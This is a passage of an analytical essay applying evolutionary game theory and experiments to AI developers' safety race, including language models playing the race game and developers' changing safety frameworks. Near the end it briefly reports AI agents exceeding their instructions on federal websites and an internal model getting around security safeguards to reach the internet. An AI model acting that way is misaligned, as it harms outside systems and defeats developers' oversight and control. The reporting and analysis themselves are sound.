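| Safety, six developers at 0.85 | 3% | 24% | under 0.001% | 0.003% |
| Safety, ten developers at 0.70 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 93% | nearly 100% |

At 0.85 and a 1 per cent mistake rate, the six developers are careful 99 per cent of the time in the stationary distribution. But if they start out racing, the chance that they will have tried anything else after 25 years is only 1 in 250, so their starting point determines what they do within any plausible race.

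Races in the laboratory are shorter still. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a race ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Over nine periods, six racing developers at 0.85 would have a 13 per cent chance of turning careful, even with a 10 per cent mistake rate.

### Muddling out of a convention

All these waits depend on the assumption that developers revise their choices without error and that mistakes come from outside. Binmore and Samuelson argue that revision itself is noisy. Their players, called muddlers, occasionally compare their payoffs, luck included, with a fixed aspiration level. A player who falls short abandons its strategy and copies someone chosen at random, and on rare occasions it copies wrongly. A careful developer might have a bad year for unrelated reasons, blame its testing, and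 copy a rival that races.

When everyone uses the same strategy, a player who gives it up has no other strategy to copy, so a copying error must produce the first deviator. After that, players who have bad luck can give up the old strategy and copy the new one, so the group can switch without further errors. In Binmore and Samuelson's example, 33 of 100 players must deviate before the others want to follow, and the mistake rate is one in a thousand. The expected wait is about 1.7 × 10^72 periods in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model and about 3 × 10^5 in Binmore and Samuelson's.

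Under the Fermi rule, too, one mistake can be enough. With six developers, a setback risk of 0.85 and β = 10, a lone careful developer had a 1.0 per cent chance of converting everyone and a lone racer 0.14 per cent. If each developer revises once a period, six developers make 6ε mistakes per period, and the average wait is one over 6ε times the chance of conversion:

| Mistake rate | Racing ends: coinciding mistakes | Racing ends: Fermi rule | Safety ends: coinciding mistakes | Safety ends: Fermi rule |
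|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51,000 periods | 1,700 | 6.8 million | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 50 million | 17,000 | 67 billion | 120,000 |

Muddling makes the waits much shorter, but 1,700 periods of six weeks is still nearly 200 years. Noisier copying shortens them further but also weakens the prediction. With β = 5 and a 1 per cent mistake rate, racing lasts about 330 periods and safety about 900, but the share of time spent in safety falls from 88 to 73 per cent.

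Muddling can also change which convention prevails. When several developers must make mistakes at once to leave a convention, only the number of mistakes matters. When they can leave one at a time, the strength of the pull back at each step matters too. Binmore and Samuelson show that the payoff-dominant convention can therefore prevail even when it is not risk-dominant. Suppose that mutual safety has a payoff of 1, and that a developer reconsidering its practice abandons it with a probability of one minus its payoff. Careful developers among careful rivals then never abandon their practice, while racers among racers usually do when they reconsider. In a large group, safety becomes the long-run convention when the setback risk exceeds 0.73, rather than 0.78.

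Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, respond differently to the complaint about waiting times. They keep best replies but let players make logit errors at a rate that is small but not close to zero. In a large well-mixed group, if the error rate is below a critical level, the wait grows exponentially with the number of players, but above that level it has an upper limit that does not depend on their number. They put the typical wait at 20 to 50 revisions per player when about 5 per cent of players err at the start. Above about 12 per cent, even a tiny payoff advantage is enough to cause a quick change.

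In a large group racing at a setback risk of 0.85, an error rate of 5 per cent is above the critical rate. If 5 per cent of the group try caution at the start, nine tenths are careful after eight or nine revisions each, or about a year at six weeks per revision. At a setback risk of 0.70, if 5 per cent of a careful group lapse at the start, nine tenths are racing after four or five revisions each, or about half a year. At error rates like these, groups reach the predicted long-run convention soon enough for the prediction to matter. Whether developers err that often is an empirical question, and with so few firms in the industry, it is hard to tell an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

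### Payoffs that move first

A wait of decades means little if the payoffs change every few months. The setback risk in particular is a guess, and developers can revise it together. Suppose ten developers are careful and put the risk at 0.85, and then a run of trouble-free releases lowers their estimate to 0.60. Mutual safety is no longer an equilibrium, so they start racing, although none of them has made a mistake in the model's sense. If an accident later brings the estimate back to 0.85, they keep racing, because racing is an equilibrium there too. A temporary change in their estimate has caused a shift that would otherwise take seven simultaneous mistakes. At a 1 per cent mistake rate, returning to safety through mistakes would take about 500,000 periods. For developers to return without mistakes, their estimate would have to rise above 0.99.

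The gap between those thresholds depends on the game. In the version Fernández Domingos and Han gave to human players, both conventions are equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 0.52 and 0.92, so changes of opinion could overturn either one more easily.

Opinion about the frontier race can change quickly. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Two weeks later, four large developers released models in the same week. Later in September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms supported him.

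Prizes and leads also change. Developers who put the setback risk at 0.62 can sustain mutual safety when the current market is much larger than the prize, but not when the prize is much larger than the market. Mutual safety could therefore be sustainable one year and not the next if investors' hopes grew faster than current sales. Leads change hands every few weeks, and each change gives a developer that has fallen behind a new reason to abandon safety.

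*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a game whose payoffs change over time. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. These firms look ahead, unlike the players in most of the models so far.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 6 per cent and lowers its rival's by 3 per cent, the firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and the risk of disaster is 1 per cent a year whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. Under Fudenberg and Koh's conditions, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace if safety research moves at less than 67 per cent of full development speed. Between 67 and 83 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria.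 Above 83 per cent, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A modest change in funding for safety research could therefore create or remove the choice between conventions long before the firms' mistakes had led them to settle on either.

How far safety research lags at the start also matters. If it moves at 80 per cent of full speed and the firms are level, they will pause to let it catch up only if the pause lasts less than about 1.6 years. If both race from a point where safety is keeping up, the pause needed exceeds that limit after about six and a half years. After that, pausing would lose them more than the risk does, so they race permanently.

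### When eventual erosion matters

Whether a policymaker should worry that a safety convention will erode depends on how many developers must lapse in the same period to end it and how many periods remain. A three-year race has 26 periods of six weeks. If ten developers start careful and each lapses in 10 per cent of periods, three lapses can be expected to coincide within about 14 periods, but four take 78. Three are enough to end the convention only when the setback risk is below 0.75. If each developer lapses in 1 per cent of periods, the convention is likely to break down during the race only if a single lapse can end it, which requires a setback risk below about 0.70.

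The model therefore predicts rapid erosion in a fairly narrow band of risk, from 0.67, the lowest level at which mutual safety sustains itself, to 0.70 or 0.75. Within that band, a one-off agreement to be careful delays erosion only briefly, by about ten periods (14 months) at a risk of 0.70 and a 1 per cent lapse rate. Frequent lapses, noisy imitation or shocks that hit everyone at once widen the band.

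Between 0.75 and 0.81, racing is still the long-run convention, but ten developers who start out careful would probably finish a three-year race without switching to it. Their starting behaviour therefore matters more than the long-run convention. The same is true of an industry that starts out racing at 0.85. Safety is the long-run convention there, but at a 1 per cent mistake rate, a government that waited for selection to bring it about would almost certainly still be waiting when the race ended.

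## Experiments with people and language models

Since selection can take longer than the race, the outcome depends heavily on how developers start out and respond to one another in the first few rounds. Experiments can test this part of the theory well, because they seldom last more than a few dozen rounds.

### Groups as strong as their weakest member

Much of the later work on coordination goes back to an experiment in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) describes the design. Each member of a group chooses an effort from 1 to 7, simultaneously and without talking. Each earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If all choose 7, they earn $1.30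 each, and if all choose 1, they earn $0.70. Anyone above the group's lowest effort wastes 10 cents for each step, so every common effort level is an equilibrium, and everyone can see that 7 is the best.

The best outcome did not survive in any group of 14 to 16 students. Their efforts varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72 per cent had dropped to 1, the most common choice in every group by then. Stochastic stability, which compares how many mistakes it takes to move between outcomes, predicts the same result. If one player mistakenly lowers their effort, all the others have a reason to lower theirs too. To climb from 1, all but one of the players must raise their effort before the last has a reason to join them. In a group of 15, it therefore takes one mistake to move down and fourteen to move up. In a pair, one mistake is enough to move either way, so the theory favours neither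 direction.

Crawford observes that most people seem to consider the highest effort a good bet in small groups but not in large ones, and Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six over ten rounds. The earlier result that fewer developers make racing more likely points the other way because it came from races between pairs, in which a lone racer takes the prize from a careful rival. The effort game better describes an industry in which one careless laboratory could cause a disaster that cancels the benefit of everyone else's precautions, so each additional developer adds another chance of such a disaster.

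Van Huyck and colleagues also made effort free for a few rounds. In the first of these, 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 per cent did. When the charge for effort returned, the same people's choices scattered again, and within five rounds 84 per cent had fallen to 1. The good convention could have sustained itself, since with everyone at 7 nobody would have gained by cutting back. Presumably it collapsed because few trusted the others to carry on under the new payoffs. The case for only temporary regulation of the short race, at setback risks between 0.67 and 0.78, also relies on a good convention sustaining itself when nobody gains by abandoning it. Coordination is hard for fifteen strangers, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a mandate will leave a lasting habit behind.

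Crawford also notes that students in large groups used past play mainly to predict what the others would do next, as the players in the 1993 models do. In pairs that stayed together, students seemed to use their choices to influence their partner as well. A handful of developers who meet in every round are closer to the fixed pairs, so the assumption of myopia probably fits them worst.

### Where a stag hunt starts and where it goes

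Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight stag hunt experiments in which 970 people played with changing partners. To compare games, they expressed each player's loss from deviating alone as a multiple of the difference between mutual stag and mutual hare. These are eight of the fourteen different games:

| Loss from leaving mutual stag | Loss from leaving mutual hare | Critical share for stag | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 8 |
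|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 91% | 96% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 69% | 90% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 69% | 73% | 53% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 60% | 56% |
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 80% | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 80% | 53% | 31% |
| 0.33 | 2.33 | 88% | 52% | 0% |

If players choose best replies, stag should spread when its share in the first round is above the critical share and decline when it is below. Nine of the fourteen games started below the critical share, and stag declined in all nine. The other five started above it, and stag gained in three, held level in one and declined in one.

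Dal Bó and colleagues then had 70 students play sixteen different stag hunts side by side for 15 rounds. Best reply correctly predicted the direction of change in thirteen games. In the other three, stag started above the critical share, so best reply predicted that it would spread, but it declined. Best reply is therefore a good first approximation. These results are averages across sessions, which differed widely. In one of the three games, more than 90 per cent of the players in one session ended up hunting stag, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in another.

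Risk dominance predicts people's choices less well than the theory suggests. Some sessions reached full coordination on stag when hare was risk-dominant. In the new experiment, stag was risk-dominant in eight games, and one of them ended with only 40 per cent of players hunting stag. The size of stag's basin of attraction better predicts how often people choose it.

Three of the games in the table come from a 2001 experiment by Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, which kept the critical share at 80 per cent and varied how much players lost by guessing wrong. By the eighth round, 71 per cent hunted stag when the losses were small, 55 per cent when they were moderate and 31 per cent when they were large. The figures for the smallest losses include a later repetition by other researchers. Players who always chose the best reply would behave the same in all three games. Under logit choice, larger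 losses make players respond more sharply, so a group that starts below the critical share leaves stag sooner. The large-loss game also offered relatively little for reaching the better convention, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the losses.

The short race at a setback risk of 0.70 is almost the same game as the one with moderate losses, since its losses on this scale are 0.18 and 0.82. In the moderate-loss game, about half the players chose stag in the eighth round, but the share ranged from 13 to 88 per cent across sessions. At a setback risk of 0.85, the short race is closest to the game in the first row, where nine in ten players chose stag from the start. Most people facing those payoffs would not need mistakes to move them away from racing.

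Choices also depend on whether people play a game by itself or as one of several. In one of the sixteen games, with a critical share of 62 per cent, only 20 per cent of students hunted stag in the last round. When other students played only that game, stag became more common over time and reached a high level. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether complexity explained the gap by adding more actions to the single game, but behaviour hardly changed.

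In a follow-up to the effort experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil made payoffs depend on the median effort of nine people, and groups quickly settled on the median of their first round. This may be the effect of precedent, but Al-Ubaydli points out that lasting differences between people would produce the same pattern. His example is a group of very cautious people, who would choose the cautious option in every round and return to it if something moved them away. Risk attitudes do not seem to be the main cause in the stag hunt, however. When Dal Bó and colleagues paid students in lottery tickets, which should make risk attitudes irrelevant, choices were much the same. Other lasting traits, such as trust, remain possible. If traits explain why an industry races, a one-off agreement would change less than the theory predicts, because the developers would drift back to racing.

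Talk improves coordination more than Aumann's argument about promises would suggest. When one player can first send a written message saying what they intend to do, pairs mostly reach the better outcome in a stag hunt, whichever action is risk-dominant. In a prisoner's dilemma, players tend to signal cooperation and then defect. A pledge between developers would therefore help most where mutual safety is already an equilibrium.

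### How large a minority must be

A committed minority keeps to a new practice whatever the others do. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, planted such minorities in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members met in random pairs, proposed names for a picture and earned money if their names matched. Once a group had agreed on a name, the planted members insisted on another. Minorities of about a quarter of the group or more won over the rest, and smaller ones failed.

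Both names were worth the same, so the critical share was one half. A quarter can still be enough if people respond to a limited sample of recent plays, as in Young's model. Occasionally the new name happens to be ahead in a player's sample, and the player switches to it. Each switch makes such samples more common, and the planted members always use the new name. If everyone in a large group samples twelve plays, the new name takes over once the planted members exceed about 24 per cent of the group.

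The same calculation gives very different answers for the race, here with samples of ten plays and a large group:

| Setback risk | Committed careful developers needed to end racing | Committed racers needed to end safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 68% | under 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% | 53% |

At 0.85 one committed laboratory might well be enough, while at 0.70 a committed majority could fail. The 25 per cent figure from the naming experiment is therefore not a general rule, because the alternatives in that game are equally good.

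*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied groups without a planted minority pushing for change. Participants' preferences changed gradually until a new norm would have served them better, but anyone who moved early faced a penalty for not conforming. A threshold model, which compares the benefit of deviating with that penalty, correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon the old norm. Many groups kept it, often even when participants set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups switched when they were helped to reach a common understanding of the benefits of changing. The people who moved first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. A few competing companies would be in a similar position, with no planted minority and a loss for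 the first to become more careful.

### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han turned the race game into an experiment. Participants recruited online each played one race against a stranger, both in the role of companies. Unsafe play was again 1.5 times as fast, and the payoffs per round were the same as in the model. Two safe players earned 1 each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. Races ended at random, after nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. The winner's risk of a setback, which wiped out all its earnings, grew with its share of unsafe rounds up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

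Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected participants to play safer at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and they expected attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence how often participants played unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants played unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent.

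This fits poorly with theories in which people make mistakes less often when they lose more by them. Against a rival who was always careful, someone who always raced could expect to earn about 10 points less than by being careful at the 60 per cent maximum, and 47 points less at 90 per cent. Under logit choice, racing would be much rarer at 90 per cent. Participants may have found the accumulating risk hard to work out, or may not have expected a careful rival.

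Unsafe play was somewhat more common, at 64.0 per cent, when the maximum was 10 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han added this condition after the first results departed from their model, and 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent condition. The difference in unsafe play is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

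The table gives each factor's effect on the log-odds of playing unsafe, from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. An effect of 0.83, for example, raises an even chance of playing unsafe to about 70 per cent.

| Factor | Simple model | Model with interactions | Preregistered model, with a baseline for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival played unsafe last round | 0.83 (p < 0.001) | 0.61 (p = 0.002) | 0.28 (p = 0.06) |
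| Participant played unsafe last round | 0.01 | −0.19 | −0.62 (p < 0.001) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.07 | −0.30 (p = 0.048) | −0.29 (p = 0.06) |
| Participant played unsafe in round 1 | 0.21 (p < 0.1) | 0.22 (p < 0.1) | not included |

Estimates without a p-value in the table are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People tended to follow their rival's last move, but this effect is much weaker in the model that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Alternatively, two players may have influenced each other to behave similarly early on, which would appear in that model as part of the pair's baseline.

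The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Position has no clear effect in the simple model. In the models with interactions, the negative estimate applies after a round in which both participants played safe. After a round in which both played unsafe, the estimates in the middle column add up to +0.21 per step, so a participant who was ahead was, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again. Falling behind may well tempt a careful player to play unsafe, but the data do not show that it drives unsafe play in general. Together, all the factors explain little of the variation between decisions.

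Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, Conditionally Safe, and one that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. Always Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can beat it with one shortcut in the first round. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium. Against an unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind and keeps its earnings from each round, while the winner bears the risk of a setback.

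With strong selection (β = 2) and 2 per cent random changes of strategy, the model predicts unsafe play of 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent at the three risk levels, which is far from what people did. The best fit has β = 0.01 and 5 per cent random changes. At that β, a player comparing itself with someone who earned 47 points more would copy that person 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. If the four strategies were equally common, half of all moves would be unsafe, so the fitted model needs to depart only slightly from 50 per cent to match the data. The fit does not establish that people revise their strategies by imitation, because each participant played a single race and none saw how anyone outside the pair had done.

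### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, put language models into this race and compared them with the human participants. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each population played unsafe in the first five rounds and which factor best predicted its later choices:

| Player | Unsafe play, rounds 1–5 | Best predictor of later choices |
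|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | Maximum risk for two, rival's last move for one |

Claude Opus 5 raced in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, which is closer to the theory's prediction than people's behavior was. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but its pattern of responses differed. No single revision rule describes all the models.

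Each model's play also varied less than people's did. A clustering method found eleven typical sequences of play, all of which occurred among people, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of only two. This matters because counting mistakes assumes that players err independently, and several companies that relied on the same model for strategic advice might all err in the same round.

Instructions to the models had a far larger effect than any measured human trait. People's choices in the gambling task were almost unrelated to how they raced (correlation −0.015). Telling a model that its company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

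Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in the races with three to five players, with ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent, so neither rate rose or fell steadily. Adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these figures do not isolate the effect of group size on racing.

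A model can also make legal moves without understanding the game. The researchers questioned one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, about the rules and about races in progress. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and made no mistakes reading single-round payoffs, but it worked out the next state of a race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Its choices changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the result depended on which letter stood for which action. Choosing a best reply requires tracking the state and calculating payoffs, so this model could have chosen best replies only by luck. The researchers did not put the same questions to the seven models in the comparison, most of which are far more capable, so the failure may not extend to them.

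Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a naming game like Centola's with groups of language-model agents. Agents met in pairs and remembered only their own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference for them. This bias arose from how agents responded to their early encounters. Every name had the same payoff, so a theory that predicts conventions from payoffs alone cannot explain the bias. Committed minorities could again overturn an established name, but the number of agents needed differed greatly between models.

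### From participants to companies

People in these experiments respond to others' latest choices roughly as best reply predicts, but they make far more mistakes than the theorems assume. If companies made mistakes as often, the waits in the previous section would shrink to a few rounds. Companies have budgets, committees and legal departments, which probably make random errors rarer and changes of course slower. These also make it more likely that one decision will govern many releases.

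Participants also knew the payoffs exactly, including the maximum setback risk, whereas no developer knows its own payoffs that precisely. It is an open question whether participants would respond in the same way to a disputed and changing estimate of the risk, or race as readily if a setback could also harm outsiders. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, a setback hurt only the winner, who stood to lose a few pounds.

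The tendency to follow a rival's last move may carry over best to AI developers, since a company can copy a competitor without knowing the risk. But each participant saw exactly what the rival had done after every round, while a developer sees its rivals' releases and published policies and only part of the testing behind them. It would therefore tend to match its rivals' visible speed more closely than their care.

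## What has happened to developers' safety norms since 2023

The safety norms developers have built since 2023 mostly concern what a company publishes and promises, because rivals can see little of its testing. Developers publish frameworks for handling dangerous models, describe their tests when they release a model, and let outsiders test it before release. Some also promised to stop if their safeguards fell behind. Each of these practices is a candidate convention, and developers have at some point departed from each one.

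### Published frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and which safeguards it will have ready before it goes further. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

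Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed commitments at an international summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its most severe risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic in publishing a framework by early 2026, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. On that count, at least four of the sixteen signatories had not published one a year after the deadline.

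The leading developers kept their frameworks, although the companies without one suffered no visible penalty. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, so imitation partly explains why the practice held. The summit, which coordinated companies around a deadline, probably explains the rest. Publishing a framework also demands little of a company, so the survival of this practice is weak evidence that a more demanding one would survive.

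Keeping to a framework is harder than adopting one. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) listed four shortfalls from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without changing the policy, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Its tests in one domain also could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal. It then changed the rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

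The models in the earlier sections don't cover a step like this. In them, a player either follows the convention or departs from it, and usually returns after a single mistake. Anthropic instead changed part of the convention to allow what had been a lapse. Its argument was reasonable, since rushed tests are worse tests, but a company could move far from its original convention through such changes without ever making a mistake in the models' sense. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the policy again, so that its third level of security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, reasoning that very few employees could steal a model. Eight days later it put that level into force for the first time.

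### System cards and outside tests

In a system card, a developer describes a new model's tests and known dangers. By 2025 the leading developers usually published one with each major model, but that year three of them released models without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no card, explaining that the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August, after researchers at rival companies had openly criticised the company.

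Google and xAI made mistakes and corrected them. OpenAI's case is more awkward, because a company that decides for itself which models the rule covers can skip the card and still say it follows the rule. If the three lapses had happened at the same time, they would have ended the safety convention in many of the examples above, but developers went on publishing system cards. It probably helped that a card takes far less time than the tests it describes and that a missing one is easy to notice.

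In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Few customers or other outsiders notice whether a company tested a model for a week or for six months, so the gain from a shorter review is immediate and the penalty is uncertain.

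In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but on 2 June 2026 he signed an order for a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Goryachev reports that Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part, with tests up to 30 days before public release. The advantage of coordinating over acting separately is that if all four wait equally long, none loses ground to the others.

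### Written strategies for a rival's lapse

Several developers have put in writing what they will do if a rival is less careful. These clauses are conditional strategies, much like those in the race game. Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's back to a footnote of 2023 that allowed for an "extreme emergency", which the company broadened a year later. OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then reversed the direction of the condition:

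| Developer and date | Where it starts | What would change its position | What it would then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Strict safeguards | A reckless actor is close to causing a global catastrophe | Might loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Strict safeguards | Another developer reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Might lower its own |
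| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strict safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Might adjust its requirements |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Existing safeguards | All relevant competitors can show strong safeguards, or Anthropic has a clear lead | Will strengthen its own, with delays if necessary |

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Between October 2024 and April 2025, three leading developers wrote down much the same strategy. They may have copied one another, or each may have responded to the same competition.

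A single rival releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause. Suppose six developers all followed such a rule mechanically, and each lapsed in this way in 1 per cent of periods. One of them would lapse about every 17 periods, and the others would follow. If they instead chose best replies at a setback risk of 0.85, they would abandon safety only if four lapsed at once, which would happen about once every 6.8 million periods.

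OpenAI's actual rule is much less mechanical. Before relaxing any safeguard, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every developer did the same, each would stay above the level of the rival it was responding to, and copying alone could not bring the whole group down to the lowest level. Fortune (2025) still reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold, and a developer under pressure to release has an incentive to find that they do.

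Anthropic's 2026 rules treat more burdensome precautions differently from less burdensome ones. Unless it has a clear lead, Anthropic will delay its models to reach strong safeguards only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have them. If even one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a comparable cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" but not a delay. Less burdensome precautions can therefore spread from one firm, while more burdensome ones need nearly every firm to adopt them first. The provision for a clear lead matches the race game, in which a developer far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win.

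### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 also ended Anthropic's implied promise to pause on its own. Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns.

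Williams and Freund describe another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had passed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Later events fit this argument, because Anthropic declared a threshold early once the promise was gone. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, although a day earlier it had judged its newest released model to be below the threshold. However, a company filing a prospectus also has legal reasons to disclose risks early.

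Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did, but it changed its rule for the stronger safeguards on later models. It now starts at a lower level and goes up if others do, whereas before it started high and could come down if others did not match it. These rules resemble the two copying strategies in Fernández Domingos and Han's model. Two developers that start safe and then copy each other stay safe, while two that start unsafe stay unsafe, even though each would become safe if the other did. If all the leading developers adopted Anthropic's new rule for their most expensive safeguards, each could be waiting for another to begin.

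The decision was plainly deliberate, so it was not a mistake in the theory's sense. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked likely, so it was responding to a lapse it expected from rivals, whereas players in the 1993 models respond only to what they have already seen. A convention is more fragile if its members leave it because they expect others to. However, Anthropic may have judged that mutual safety at the next level was never an equilibrium, in which case it had no convention to leave.

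The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments by rewriting the policy, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They were less troubled by losing the promise to pause, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to keep it and partly because the old escape clause had already made every commitment conditional. They preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

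In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing regular assessments of overall risk and a list of safety goals. It has kept up both so far. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed one goal, a better internal method for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early. Rivals can learn more about Anthropic's risks from these documents than from the old policy, but the documents commit the company to less.

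### Pauses that no policy required

In the months after the rewrite, several of the most visible moves by leading developers went in the opposite direction. OpenAI halted development of its models in July 2026, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the second halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the halt to an internal model that got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

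Anthropic followed on 30 November. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than a hundred others. Lotz reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

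OpenAI's two halts look like a response to changed payoffs. When a developer's own agents break into other people's systems, its estimate of its setback risk should rise, and in the race game a high enough estimate makes caution the best choice whatever rivals do. Anthropic's delay is closer to a deliberate deviation towards a convention the company would prefer if others joined it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

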